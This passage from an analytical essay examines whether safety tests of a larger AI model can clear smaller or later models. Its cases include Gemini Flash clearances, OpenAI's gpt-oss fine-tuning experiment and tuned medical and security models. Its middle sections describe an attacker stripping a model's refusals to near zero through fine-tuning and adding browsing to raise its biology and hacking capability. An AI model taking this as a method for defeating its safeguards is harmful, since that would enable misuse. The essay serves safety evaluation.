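Li probably overstates how regular the pattern is. Li dropped a question as ambiguous if a weaker reference model got it right and a stronger one got it wrong. Some of those questions may well have been ambiguous, but dropping them also removes some of the cases in which a smaller model can recall a fact that a larger one can't. Even after this filtering, the scores estimate a model's size only to within a factor of about three in either direction. They therefore support treating a 100B model as an upper bound for a 5B one much better than treating a 30B model as an upper bound for a 20B one.

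A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of computing and worked out the best balance for each skill. The best balance had more parameters for knowledge questions and more text for code. To check whether this depended on their data, they varied the share of knowledge-rich documents from 22% to 85% and the share of code over a similarly wide range. The best balance shifted, but knowledge still needed more parameters than code. So training a small model on more text can partly make up for its size in coding, but less so in factual knowledge. The experiment used code as a stand-in for reasoning, and it measured the probability the models assigned to the right answers, not whether they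 could complete a task.

So the bound does seem firmer for knowledge when the models have similar training data. This is reassuring for biology, since Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities come from combining world knowledge rather than from reasoning. A less knowledgeable model may also mislead its user. On SimpleQA, the 20b answers 91% of the questions incorrectly and the 120b 78%, and an untrained attacker can't easily tell which instructions are wrong.

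Internet access weakens the bound, because a model can look up what it doesn't know. Tools narrow the gap between the two gpt-oss models at high effort, from 8.6 points to 6.7 on GPQA Diamond and from 4.0 to 1.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. (At lower effort, they don't narrow it consistently.) A test of recall without browsing may therefore exaggerate how much worse off an attacker would be with the smaller model.

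The gap between the two models varies across agent tasks. They are almost level on SWE-bench, but the 120b leads by 10 points or more on Aider Polyglot and both parts of Tau-Bench. Hacking challenges look most like SWE-bench, since both involve working through unfamiliar code. But Wallace and colleagues found that most of the 120b's failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. If those habits limit its hacking, the Tau-Bench gap may be more relevant, and the 120b's hacking result would be a more reliable upper bound for the 20b than the SWE-bench scores suggest. Settling this would require testing the 20b on hacking.

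### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, larger models score lower than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest that produced 11 datasets of such tasks, and proposes four causes. A larger model may be more inclined to repeat a memorised phrase instead of following the instructions, or to copy bad patterns in its training data. It may also solve an easier problem that resembles the real one, or follow examples that are correct but misleading. An older example is TruthfulQA, a test on which larger models are more likely to answer with popular misconceptions (*Emergent inabilities?*, 2023).

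These tasks are mostly traps for the model, and avoiding them would not make a small model much more useful to an attacker. Some of the effects also disappear at larger sizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters and found that only four of the 11 still showed inverse scaling. On other tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered, probably because only the largest models could ignore the distracting easier problem. A U-shaped curve can still invalidate the upper bound. If the largest model in a family is at the bottom of the U, the smaller models will outperform it, even if a much larger one would do better.

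Other reversals may come from how testers ask the question. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems and found 115, or 7.7%, on which models of up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than much larger ones. Hakim suspected that the large models were getting these problems wrong because they wrote too much, and retested seven of the models on the 115 problems with instructions to be brief. The large models improved by 26 percentage points and the small ones dropped by 3. In school mathematics and in science, two of the five subject areas, the large models overtook the small ones.

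Part of that recovery is probably chance. Hakim had picked the problems because the small models did better on them, and some of that lead would have disappeared in any second test with different wording. But the result suggests that a small model's higher score can be read in two ways. Condition 2 may be false, or the testers may only have used a prompt that suited the small model better. In the second case, condition 1 has failed, and the large model is more capable than its score suggests. In either case, the large model's score is no longer a safe upper bound.

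Saxena and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they compared models from the same family on standard tests instead of tests designed as traps. Across all pairs of sizes, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). Some gaps were large, such as on school science questions about particle motion and energy, where Gemma 3 12B answered 95% correctly and Gemma 3 27B only 51%. Such reversals occurred in at least three of the four families on thirteen subtasks, including university-level organic chemistry and thermodynamics.

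Many of the 375 cases may still be noise. Only 133 pass the usual test of statistical significance, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons the researchers made. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. When they asked for it in the prompt, the smaller model still did better in 96 of the cases, but the larger model did better in 101. Still, it's unlikely that all the cases are noise. Three of the researchers checked a sample of the questions that only the smaller model had answered correctly. They judged that the larger model had made a genuine mistake on 84% of them and that the rest were faulty or ambiguous.

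It can also be unclear which model in a family is the "largest". InternVL3.5's 241B model has the most parameters in total but uses only 28 billion at a time, while the 38B model uses all of its parameters. On questions about the mechanics of materials, the 38B model scored 62.1% and the 241B model scored 27.6%, the same as the 1B. A developer who chose which model to test by total parameter count would pick the one that did worse on these questions, though the gap may be partly luck because the subtask is small (the scores fit a set of 29 questions).

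Saxena and colleagues do not blame size itself, because models in these families can also differ in training data, post-training and the component that processes images. That caution is sensible in a study of scaling, but it doesn't reassure a developer who wants to declare a whole family safe, since models in a family often differ in these ways.

None of these tests measures a dangerous capability, and a reversal on one narrow subtask need not affect a whole domain. Planning a biological attack takes many skills, and a small model that is better at one of them is more dangerous overall only if that skill is what limits the larger model. The counts are most useful for judging how far a developer can safely extend a result. Reversals occurred in about 6% of comparisons between neighbouring sizes, but in just over 1% of those between the smallest and largest. By this measure, Meta's inference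 from a 405B model to a 1B is much safer than inferring from a 27B to a 12B would be.

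## Can an older flagship clear a newer, smaller model?

Developers use a large model's safety results to clear a smaller model released later, as Meta did when it relied on Llama 3.1 for Llama 3.2. Those models differed so much in size that the delay hardly mattered. When the models are closer in size and the delay is longer, better training can make the new small model more capable than the old large one.

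Google's Gemini models are the best-documented case. Pro is the flagship, Flash is faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite is cheaper still. The model cards give no parameter counts, so outsiders have to judge relative size from the names and prices. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $12.00 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, $7.50 from 3.6 Flash and $2.50 from 3.5 Flash-Lite. All these models are closed, so Google can withdraw one if its clearance turns out to be wrong.

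### The two Pro models behind the clearances

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the first full set of tests, which covered weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. For weapons, Google used multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and asked experts to try to extract help they couldn't find on the web. Gemini 3 Pro reached none of Google's critical capability levels. In hacking, it solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set and none of 13 in a newer set. That was enough to reach Google's "alert threshold", which is set below the critical level to flag models that may reach that level before the next full assessment.

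Even this reference test relied partly on results from other models. Google ran the full weapons tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited checks on the final version. It also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which novices used several companies' models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In February 2026 Google repeated the full evaluation for a new flagship and published the results in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google ran most of the tests in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor and again crossed the alert threshold for that domain, but it stayed below the critical level. It stayed below the alert threshold in every other domain.

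Google also explains in that card why one test can cover later models. It calls the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. Write $A$ for the alert threshold, $T$ for the critical level, and $g$ for the most that capability could rise before the next test. A model that scores below $A$ then clears its successors as long as

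$$A + g \le T.$$

This argument differs from the upper-bound assumption because it allows the newer model to be more capable than the tested one. With an alert threshold of 40 and a critical level of 50, a Pro model at 35 can clear a Flash model at 43. The argument fails if progress is faster than Google expected, or if the tested model had already passed the alert threshold.

### How the reason changed

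Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, and its first reason is that Flash is "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro." Google had built Flash from Pro, and the two models were a month apart. Google also reports that Gemini 3 Flash "significantly outperforms" Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous generation's flagship, so the older Pro could not have served as an upper bound on Flash's capabilities.

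Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (March 2026) gives the same kind of reason and adds that Google's own assessments showed the model to be less capable than 3.1 Pro. The card doesn't list 3.1 Pro's scores beside Flash-Lite's, but later cards allow the comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, Flash-Lite scores 16.0% and 3.1 Pro scores 44.4%.

In May Google stopped claiming that Flash was less capable than Pro. Instead, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the new model "excels at agents and coding" but has no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" relevant to frontier safety compared with 3.1 Pro. Google therefore considered it unlikely to reach any critical level.

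A Gemini 3.5 Pro would normally have provided a fresh reference test, but Google did not release one. When Google launched three smaller models in July, it described 3.5 Pro as still in testing, and *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (Axios, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the model was months behind schedule. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that by early September Google had repeatedly delayed its flagship. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore remained the newest fully tested model until August, and Google relied on it again in *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (Google DeepMind, 2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), with nearly the same wording as in May.

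The table lists the releases in order. The last column includes only dangerous-capability tests that Google mentions in the card, and Google may have run others.

| Release | Model behind the clearance | Google's reason | Reported tests of the new model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 3 Pro | Less capable than 3 Pro | None |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026) | 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Less capable than 3.1 Pro | None |
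| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3.1 Pro | No material increase over 3.1 Pro in the relevant domains | Hacking |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | 3.1 Pro | No material increase over 3.1 Pro in the relevant domains | None |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.1 Pro | No material increase over 3.1 Pro in the relevant domains | Hacking |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.7 Flash | Tested directly | All domains |
| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | No material increase over 3.7 Flash in the relevant domains | None |

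### Did Flash outscore the Pro model that cleared it?

Google's May model card gives 13 results for both the newer, smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Flash is ahead on ten. Its largest leads are in financial analysis (57.9% to 43.0%) and knowledge work, and it also leads in coding, tool use and operating a computer. Pro is ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and one of two tests of finding information in long documents.

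Some of the ten leads are too small to mean much. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing software, Flash leads by 0.9 points. The coding results also mix sources. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), Google ran Terminal-Bench, a test of working at a command line, on 3.5 Flash but took 3.1 Pro's score from a public leaderboard. Pro's score rose from 70.3% in May to 73.8% in the July card, which cut Flash's lead from 5.9 points to 2.4 although Flash's own score had not changed.

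By July such details no longer affected the ranking. 3.6 Flash leads 3.1 Pro on all ten results Google lists for both. The table also includes 3.5 Flash-Lite's results, taken from that model's own card.

| Test | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 54.2% | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 12% | — | 37% | 49% |
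| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 73.8% | 54.0% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (knowledge work, rating) | 965 | 1140 | 1349 | 1421 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 76.2% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| CharXiv (reading charts, no tools) | 83.3% | 74.5% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| CharXiv (with tools) | 83.2% | 76.5% | 84.9% | 89.4% |
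| MRCR v2 (long documents, 128,000 tokens) | 84.9% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 91.8% |
| MRCR v2 (1 million tokens) | 26.3% | 21.3% | 26.6% | 54.0% |

Flash-Lite, by contrast, trails 3.1 Pro on seven of the nine results they share, ties on one, and leads only in knowledge work. Google repeats in its model card that Flash-Lite "excels at agents and coding", although it is almost 20 points behind Pro on Terminal-Bench. The old reason for extending a larger model's safety results to a smaller one, that the smaller one is "less capable", would have fitted Flash-Lite fairly well.

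It fits 3.6 Flash badly. In the July card, Google still describes 3.1 Pro as "the most generally capable model" at the time of publication, although Flash scores highest in every row of a table in the same card. Both could be true, because Google left Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2, on which 3.5 Flash had trailed in May, out of the July table. Google may also have copied the sentence from the earlier cards without rechecking it.

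### How good was Google's reasoning?

Google's conclusion requires only that Flash be no great advance in weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI research, not that it be weaker overall. Some independent evidence supports this for 3.5 Flash. On AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge that penalises wrong guesses, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* (2026) reports 23 points for 3.5 Flash and 33 for 3.1 Pro. Together with the result on Humanity's Last Exam, this suggests that Flash had improved in agent skills but was still behind in knowledge. Since help with biological weapons depends heavily on knowledge, Pro's safety result was a reasonable guide to Flash's in that area.

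The benchmark tables may also understate the capabilities of the model that Google tested. Google ran its weapons, manipulation and AI-research tests on 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, whereas the scores in the table are presumably for the ordinary version. A Flash model can beat ordinary Pro and still fall short of Pro with Deep Think. Hacking was the exception, because Deep Think gave 3.1 Pro no advantage there and made it do considerably worse once cost was taken into account. Earlier models had also passed the alert threshold in hacking, so the safety buffer no longer applied and it was the right domain to test again. Google retested it for both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash and found both below the critical level, but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how far below.

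The case for 3.6 Flash is weaker. AI research is one of the domains in Google's framework, and on MLE-Bench the model scores 63.9% to 3.1 Pro's 42.6%. A gain of 21 points on machine-learning engineering seems like a "material increase" in that domain. Google would probably answer that its critical levels for AI research are very high, since they concern substantially accelerating AI progress or automating a whole research team. That would be a good reason to expect 3.6 Flash to stay below those levels, but Google's stated reason is based on the size of the gain rather than the model's distance from the threshold.

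The two models' training data also differed. Google gives March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of 3.6 Flash, a month after it released 3.1 Pro, so Flash's training data included some material that could not have been in Pro's. By July, the tested model was more a separately developed relative of the new one than a larger version of it. Google built 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash and 3.6 Flash on 3.5 Flash, while 3.1 Pro came from 3 Pro.

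In addition to the clearance, Google announced stronger safeguards for 3.6 Flash against misuse for weapons and cyberattacks in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. A developer can add such safeguards to a closed model even when it believes the model is below the threshold, and they reduce the harm from a mistaken clearance.

### What Google found when it tested Flash

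In August Google gave a Flash model the full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no critical level. It also stayed below the "tracked" levels, a lower tier for significant but less than severe harm that Google had introduced in April. (When the card first appeared, Google DeepMind promised the detailed report "shortly" and added a link to it later.)

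The result for weapons was new. Experts who sought help from 3.7 Flash found a modest advantage over using the web, and some of them obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google decided that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It placed the model below the critical level because average scores in the expert tests were modest and the model gave some details only when an expert steered it towards them.

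Gemini 3.1 Pro had been below that alert threshold in February, but 3.7 Flash reached it. If Google had cleared 3.7 Flash based on the Pro results, as it had done with the two previous Flash models, it would have concluded correctly that the model was below the critical level but missed the warning that it was getting close. The change may not be entirely due to the model. Google had revised its framework in between, it doesn't publish the exact alert threshold, and its experts may have become better at drawing out information.

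It is unclear when the Flash line crossed the alert threshold, because Google reports no weapons tests of 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash. On LABBench2, which tests biology research tasks, 3.6 Flash scores 76.1% and 3.7 Flash 82.1%. The gap is small enough that 3.6 Flash might have reached the alert threshold too. The August test does support Google's earlier conclusion about the critical levels. If 3.7 Flash is below those levels and is at least as capable as 3.6 Flash in each domain, then 3.6 Flash was below them too. This reasoning applies the same upper-bound assumption from a newer model to an older one.

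The cards don't explain why Google ran a full test in August and not in July. The step from 3.6 to 3.7 was not unusually large. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, measured a gain of four points on its general index, from 52 to 56. But the total gain since 3.1 Pro had become very large, from 12% to 65.3% on DeepSWE. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares a new model with the last fully assessed one. This is sensible because if a developer compared each release only with the one before, a family could cross the threshold through a series of small gains, none of which counted as material. Suppose the threshold is 50, the tested model is at 40, and the developer treats any gain below five points as minor. Three successive gains of four points would take the family to 52 with no new test.

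A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) followed the rule by comparing the new model with 3.7 Flash. This is a much closer match than 3.1 Pro was for 3.6 Flash, since 3.8 builds directly on 3.7. But 3.7 Flash had crossed the alert threshold for both weapons and hacking, and the safety-buffer argument covers only successors of a model that stayed below it. In those two domains, the clearance therefore depends entirely on Google's finding that 3.8 Flash brought no material increase. Google describes the model as an advance in software engineering, which is closely related to hacking, yet it doesn't report repeating the extra hacking tests it ran for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, though they may be among the "assessments" it mentions. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, 3.8 Flash again has safeguards against misuse for weapons, so users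 don't get unrestricted access to its capabilities.

### How much can one generation change?

Google's open-weight Gemma models show how much a small model can improve in one generation. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, has an effective two billion parameters. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Google reports 37.5% for E2B and 20.8% for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model of the previous generation, or about 11 and 6 of the 30 problems. But on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the older 27B model leads by 67.6% to 60.0%.

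Much of the change in mathematics probably comes from Gemma 4 reasoning in writing before it answers, which Gemma 3 did not do. Gemma 3 27B might have scored considerably higher if someone had trained it to reason this way, so its 20.8% probably understates what an attacker could get from it. A clearance based on the old score would still be unsound, because a developer who tested the 27B model as released would have measured it without this reasoning, and the result would not have been an upper bound for a small model that has it.

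The MMLU Pro result fits the earlier evidence that a model's size limits its knowledge more than its reasoning. A test of the older 27B model would therefore be a better guide to what E2B knows about pathogens than to how well it can work through a hacking problem. Even for knowledge, the older model leads a model several times smaller by only 7.6 points, a gap that another generation of progress could close.

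A newer model can be smaller than an older flagship without being less capable, so the developer has to compare each release, in each dangerous domain, with the last model it fully tested. For Gemini, the claim that Flash was less capable was plausible in December but false on every listed benchmark in July, although Flash remained the cheaper and presumably smaller model throughout.

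## Does fine-tuning for one domain break the bound?

Suppose a developer sets its danger threshold for hacking at 70 on an imaginary scale. The developer has a large and a small model, and both improve with further training on hacking problems.

| Model | As released | After training on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 55 | 62 |
| Small | 45 | 58 |

The tuned small model scores 58, which is higher than the large model as released (55) but lower than the large model with the same training (62). So the upper-bound assumption holds here only if the developer tests the large model after tuning it.

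With a threshold of 70, testing the large model untuned does no harm, because all four scores are below 70. With a threshold of 57, the developer would measure 55 and clear the family, but anyone who then trained the small model on hacking would have a model above the threshold. If the developer had tuned the large model first, it would have scored 62, and the developer would have had no grounds to clear either model.

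Capability, as defined earlier, is the most an attacker could get out of a model, including by fine-tuning it. The large model's capability was therefore already 62 at the first test, which underestimated it by seven points. This is a failure of elicitation (condition 1). Condition 2 fails only if the small model overtakes the tuned large one, for example by scoring 65. That could happen if the small model responds better to the training, or if the attacker can't afford to tune the large one.

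A small model fine-tuned for one domain that beats a large general model is weaker evidence against the bound than it looks. It shows that the large model's score as released is too low to serve as a bound, but not how the large model would score with the same training.

### OpenAI's experiment on the larger gpt-oss model

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before deciding whether to release it. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the experiment, assumed an attacker with technical skill, the seven-figure budget mentioned earlier, and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at a task. The attacker can also collect expert data in a dangerous field, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch and so has to start from the released weights.

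The researchers first gave the model the helpful-only training described earlier, which they report can bring refusals close to 0% while preserving scores on general science questions. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking, with a web browser as one of its tools.

For biology they used four tests. One was the multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, and another consisted of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. In the other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model had to find what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. SecureBio contributed four more tests, including a set of 70 questions that only a few experts in the world could be expected to answer.

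The tuned model improved on many of these tests, but most of the gain came from removing refusals and giving it a browser, and the biology training seems to have added less. On ProtocolQA the model stayed below the expert baseline even though the researchers had added training data aimed at that weakness.

They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. The tuned gpt-oss was one point ahead of o3 on the multiple-choice test and behind on the other three. (OpenAI's model card puts o3 ahead on the multiple-choice test too, perhaps because the researchers had tested a near-final version of gpt-oss.) The two models were about level across SecureBio's tests. This comparison is also an upper-bound argument, with o3 as the bound, and it is better than an argument from size because OpenAI measured both models in the relevant field.

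The tuned gpt-oss was generally more capable than other open models, though often only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of Kimi K2, DeepSeek and Qwen 3 Thinking on the long questions. It was clearly ahead of all three only on TroubleshootingBench. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek by about three to five points.

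Here a tuned model was compared with untuned ones, as in the invented example. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the rivals could do in the worst case. OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. Equal training for the rivals would probably have reduced gpt-oss's lead, so the error was on the cautious side for that purpose. When gpt-oss had no tuning or browsing, at least one open rival matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests.

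Training on hacking helped very little. The tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level challenges, but within the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it scored three percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to reach a 75% success rate. They think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many on a private copy of some software, but that it would probably deter anyone trying to avoid detection on a live system.

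Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped most in biology, but they made little or no difference on the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. The model didn't try browsing in 74% of cases, and browsing helped in only 4%. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and complete long tasks before release, which probably left less for the extra training to add.

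The researchers also checked whether withholding biology data had made gpt-oss safer. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before training it. It had not done the same for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, so the researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After they removed both models' refusals, the two performed about equally.

So halving the data doesn't seem to have reduced the danger much. Wallace and colleagues cautiously suggest that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. I am wary of relying on that, because the evidence comes from a single pair of models that may differ in other ways, and it concerns the datasets OpenAI had halved, not the hazardous documents it had filtered out.

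Overall, they concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what open models can already do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached High in either field, and the company released it.

### METR's review and the attacker it left out

METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counts eight, probably because it considers one of the urgent items only partly addressed.

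OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI was more willing to improve the tuning than to widen the testing, adopting five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of six on additional tests.

METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. It also fell short on a new evaluation, TroubleshootingBench. Whether OpenAI would classify a model as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on ProtocolQA. OpenAI adopted METR's recommendation to run further checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again.

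METR's remaining concern was the threshold for calling a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds it fixed before testing. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. Outsiders can see roughly where the large model scored, but because they don't know $T$ in the earlier formula, they can't tell how much room the result leaves for a smaller variant that turns out slightly better than expected.

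METR also notes in a footnote that OpenAI did not ask it to consider whether someone with more resources than the assumed attacker could make the model more dangerous, on purpose or by accident. METR's example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights.

This gap seems to me more serious than its place in a footnote suggests. The start-up may intend no harm, but someone without its expertise could download its model and misuse it. Wallace and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they note that training for ordinary science or security work can produce dangerous ability as a by-product. But their experiment estimates what one attacker could do with the model OpenAI released, and specialists may keep improving that model for years.

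### What does the experiment support for the 20b?

OpenAI supplied the tuned large model for a like-for-like comparison. Extending the safety result to gpt-oss-20b requires assuming that the same training would not make it more capable than the tuned 120b, or at least not by enough to reach High. Wallace and colleagues tuned only the 120b, so this remains an inference.

For hacking it is a good one. The 20b went through the same kind of training before release, so it probably has little left to gain from hacking challenges either. It might still end up level with the 120b, since their competitive programming ratings with tools are close (2,516 and 2,622). As noted earlier, that would very probably leave it below High.

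The inference is less secure for biology. The gains there came mostly from removing refusals and adding a browser, and an attacker could do both to the 20b. Removing refusals only exposes knowledge a model already has, and the 20b has less. But a browser supplies some of the missing knowledge, so tuning might narrow the gap between the two models. I still expect the 20b to stay behind, because it does worse on science questions even with tools. How safe that makes it depends on a threshold OpenAI hasn't published.

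The assumed attacker also fits the 120b better than the 20b. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the 120b and almost ten times fewer for the 20b, or a little over 210,000. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, a million dollars buys about 333,000 hours, which is a sixth of what the 120b needed but more than the 20b's whole training run. So the assumption that an attacker can't start from scratch rests partly on the cost of computing for the 120b, but almost entirely on expertise and data for the 20b.

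None of this makes the 20b likely to be dangerous, since someone who could train a good model from scratch wouldn't need OpenAI's weights. But many more organisations could do the heavy retraining that METR describes on a small model than on a large one. Running the same biology training on the 20b would have shown directly what the assumed attacker could achieve with it, instead of leaving that to inference, but it would not have settled the wider question about heavy retraining.

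### Small models for medicine and drug development

Developers already release small models with extra training in one field. Google's MedGemma models, for example, are built on Gemma 3 and released with open weights for use in medicine. In *MedGemma*, Golden and Pilgrim (2025) introduced new versions that July as the company's most capable open models for health applications.

BiopharmaTrend's *Google Expands MedGemma Collection With Multimodal Health AI Models for Open Development* reports Google's figure of 87.7% for the 27B MedGemma model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model came within three points of DeepSeek R1, a larger, widely used general model, at a tenth of the running cost. DeepSeek R1's lead would probably grow if it had equal medical training. On this test, specialisation nearly made up for the difference in size, but the larger model remained a valid bound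 even without tuning.

Scores on narrower tasks can change much more. According to The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications*, accuracy in detecting a collapsed lung rose from 59.7 to 71.5, and the score for classifying tissue under a microscope rose from 32.8 to 94.5. Reinforcement learning also halved the error rate in retrieving information from patient records. A developer that measured 32.8 and allowed a ten-point margin for elicitation would have greatly underestimated what the model could learn to do.

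I doubt that gains this large carry over to planning an attack. Image classification is easy to train because every example has a known answer and the task stays the same. Finding the fault in an unfamiliar laboratory procedure is much less uniform, and OpenAI's extra training did not bring gpt-oss up to the expert baseline on that task. The MedGemma results are stronger evidence of risk from narrow tools, such as a model that classifies molecules, than from general help with weapons.

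Size still matters among the medical models. AuntMinnie's *Google launches MedGemma update* reports that when Google released MedGemma 1.5, a newer 4B version, it still recommended the older 27B for more complex work with text. But the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists abilities that the 4B adds to the collection, including analysis of three-dimensional CT and MRI scans. A test of the older 27B could not have measured these abilities.

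TxGemma is a set of drug-development models that Google built by training Gemma 2 on a large body of therapeutic data. *TxGemma* (2025) claims that they match or beat the best general and specialist models across a wide range of prediction and text-generation tasks. If so, they are a clearer example than MedGemma of specialist training making up for size. Google also built them into an agent that solves problems in several steps. An attacker could likewise use a general model to plan and a small specialist to make predictions, and testing either alone would miss what the pair can do.

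A model that helps develop safe drugs has to learn something about which molecules are harmful. The parent models' safety results are a poor guide to that knowledge. The dangerous-capability results in the Gemma 2 model card cover hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion, none of which therapeutic training is likely to change. Google did test Gemma 3's knowledge of biological and chemical hazards and judged it low, but it tested the model before its medical training.

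Ordinary medical benchmarks don't test for dangerous knowledge. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes five types of medical evaluation (text questions, image classification, questions about images, chest X-ray reports and the behaviour of agents), plus some general benchmarks from outside medicine. All of these measure how useful the model is. A model with a high score may also know more about pathogens, but only a test of that knowledge would show whether it does. Most of what a doctor knows is of no use for making a weapon, so any increase in dangerous knowledge could well be small.

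### Google's security models

The strongest cases come from computer security, where Google has tuned two of its Flash models. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a version of 3.5 Flash trained further to find, confirm and repair security flaws. Google followed it with 3.8 Flash Cyber in September 2026, and both models are closed. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) gives the score on CyberGym, a test of finding real software flaws, and SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* adds the comparison with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

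| Task | Tuned Flash model | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 3.5 Flash Cyber: 55 | 3.5 Flash: 47; Claude Opus 4.6: 36 |
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 3.8 Flash Cyber: 86.2% | A Claude Mythos model: lower |
| Repairing flaws (CWE-Bench) | 3.8 Flash Cyber: 47.2% | "A leading frontier model": 47.8% |
| Correct repairs in Chrome | 3.8 Flash Cyber: 2.6 times as many | Best commercial models, "much larger" |
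| Penetration testing by the security company Wiz | 3.8 Flash Cyber: 7.5–9.7% higher recall | Other leading models |

The first row isolates the effect of tuning. With the same number of runs, 3.5 Flash Cyber found 19 more flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and ordinary 3.5 Flash found 11 more than Opus. The security training accounts for the other eight, so most of the lead came from the general model that Google started with. The tuned model also found ten flaws that neither of the others caught, which suggests that it had learned to look in different places as well as to search more efficiently.

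Google produced or selected nearly all of these results, and the choice of rival models favoured its own at least once. In a test on recent changes to Chrome's code, Popa and Flynn left out competitors' models newer than Opus 4.6 because those models refused to do the task. That is a fair reason to omit a score, but it means we can't tell from the comparison whether the tuned Flash model was more capable than the best large models of the time or only less likely to refuse.

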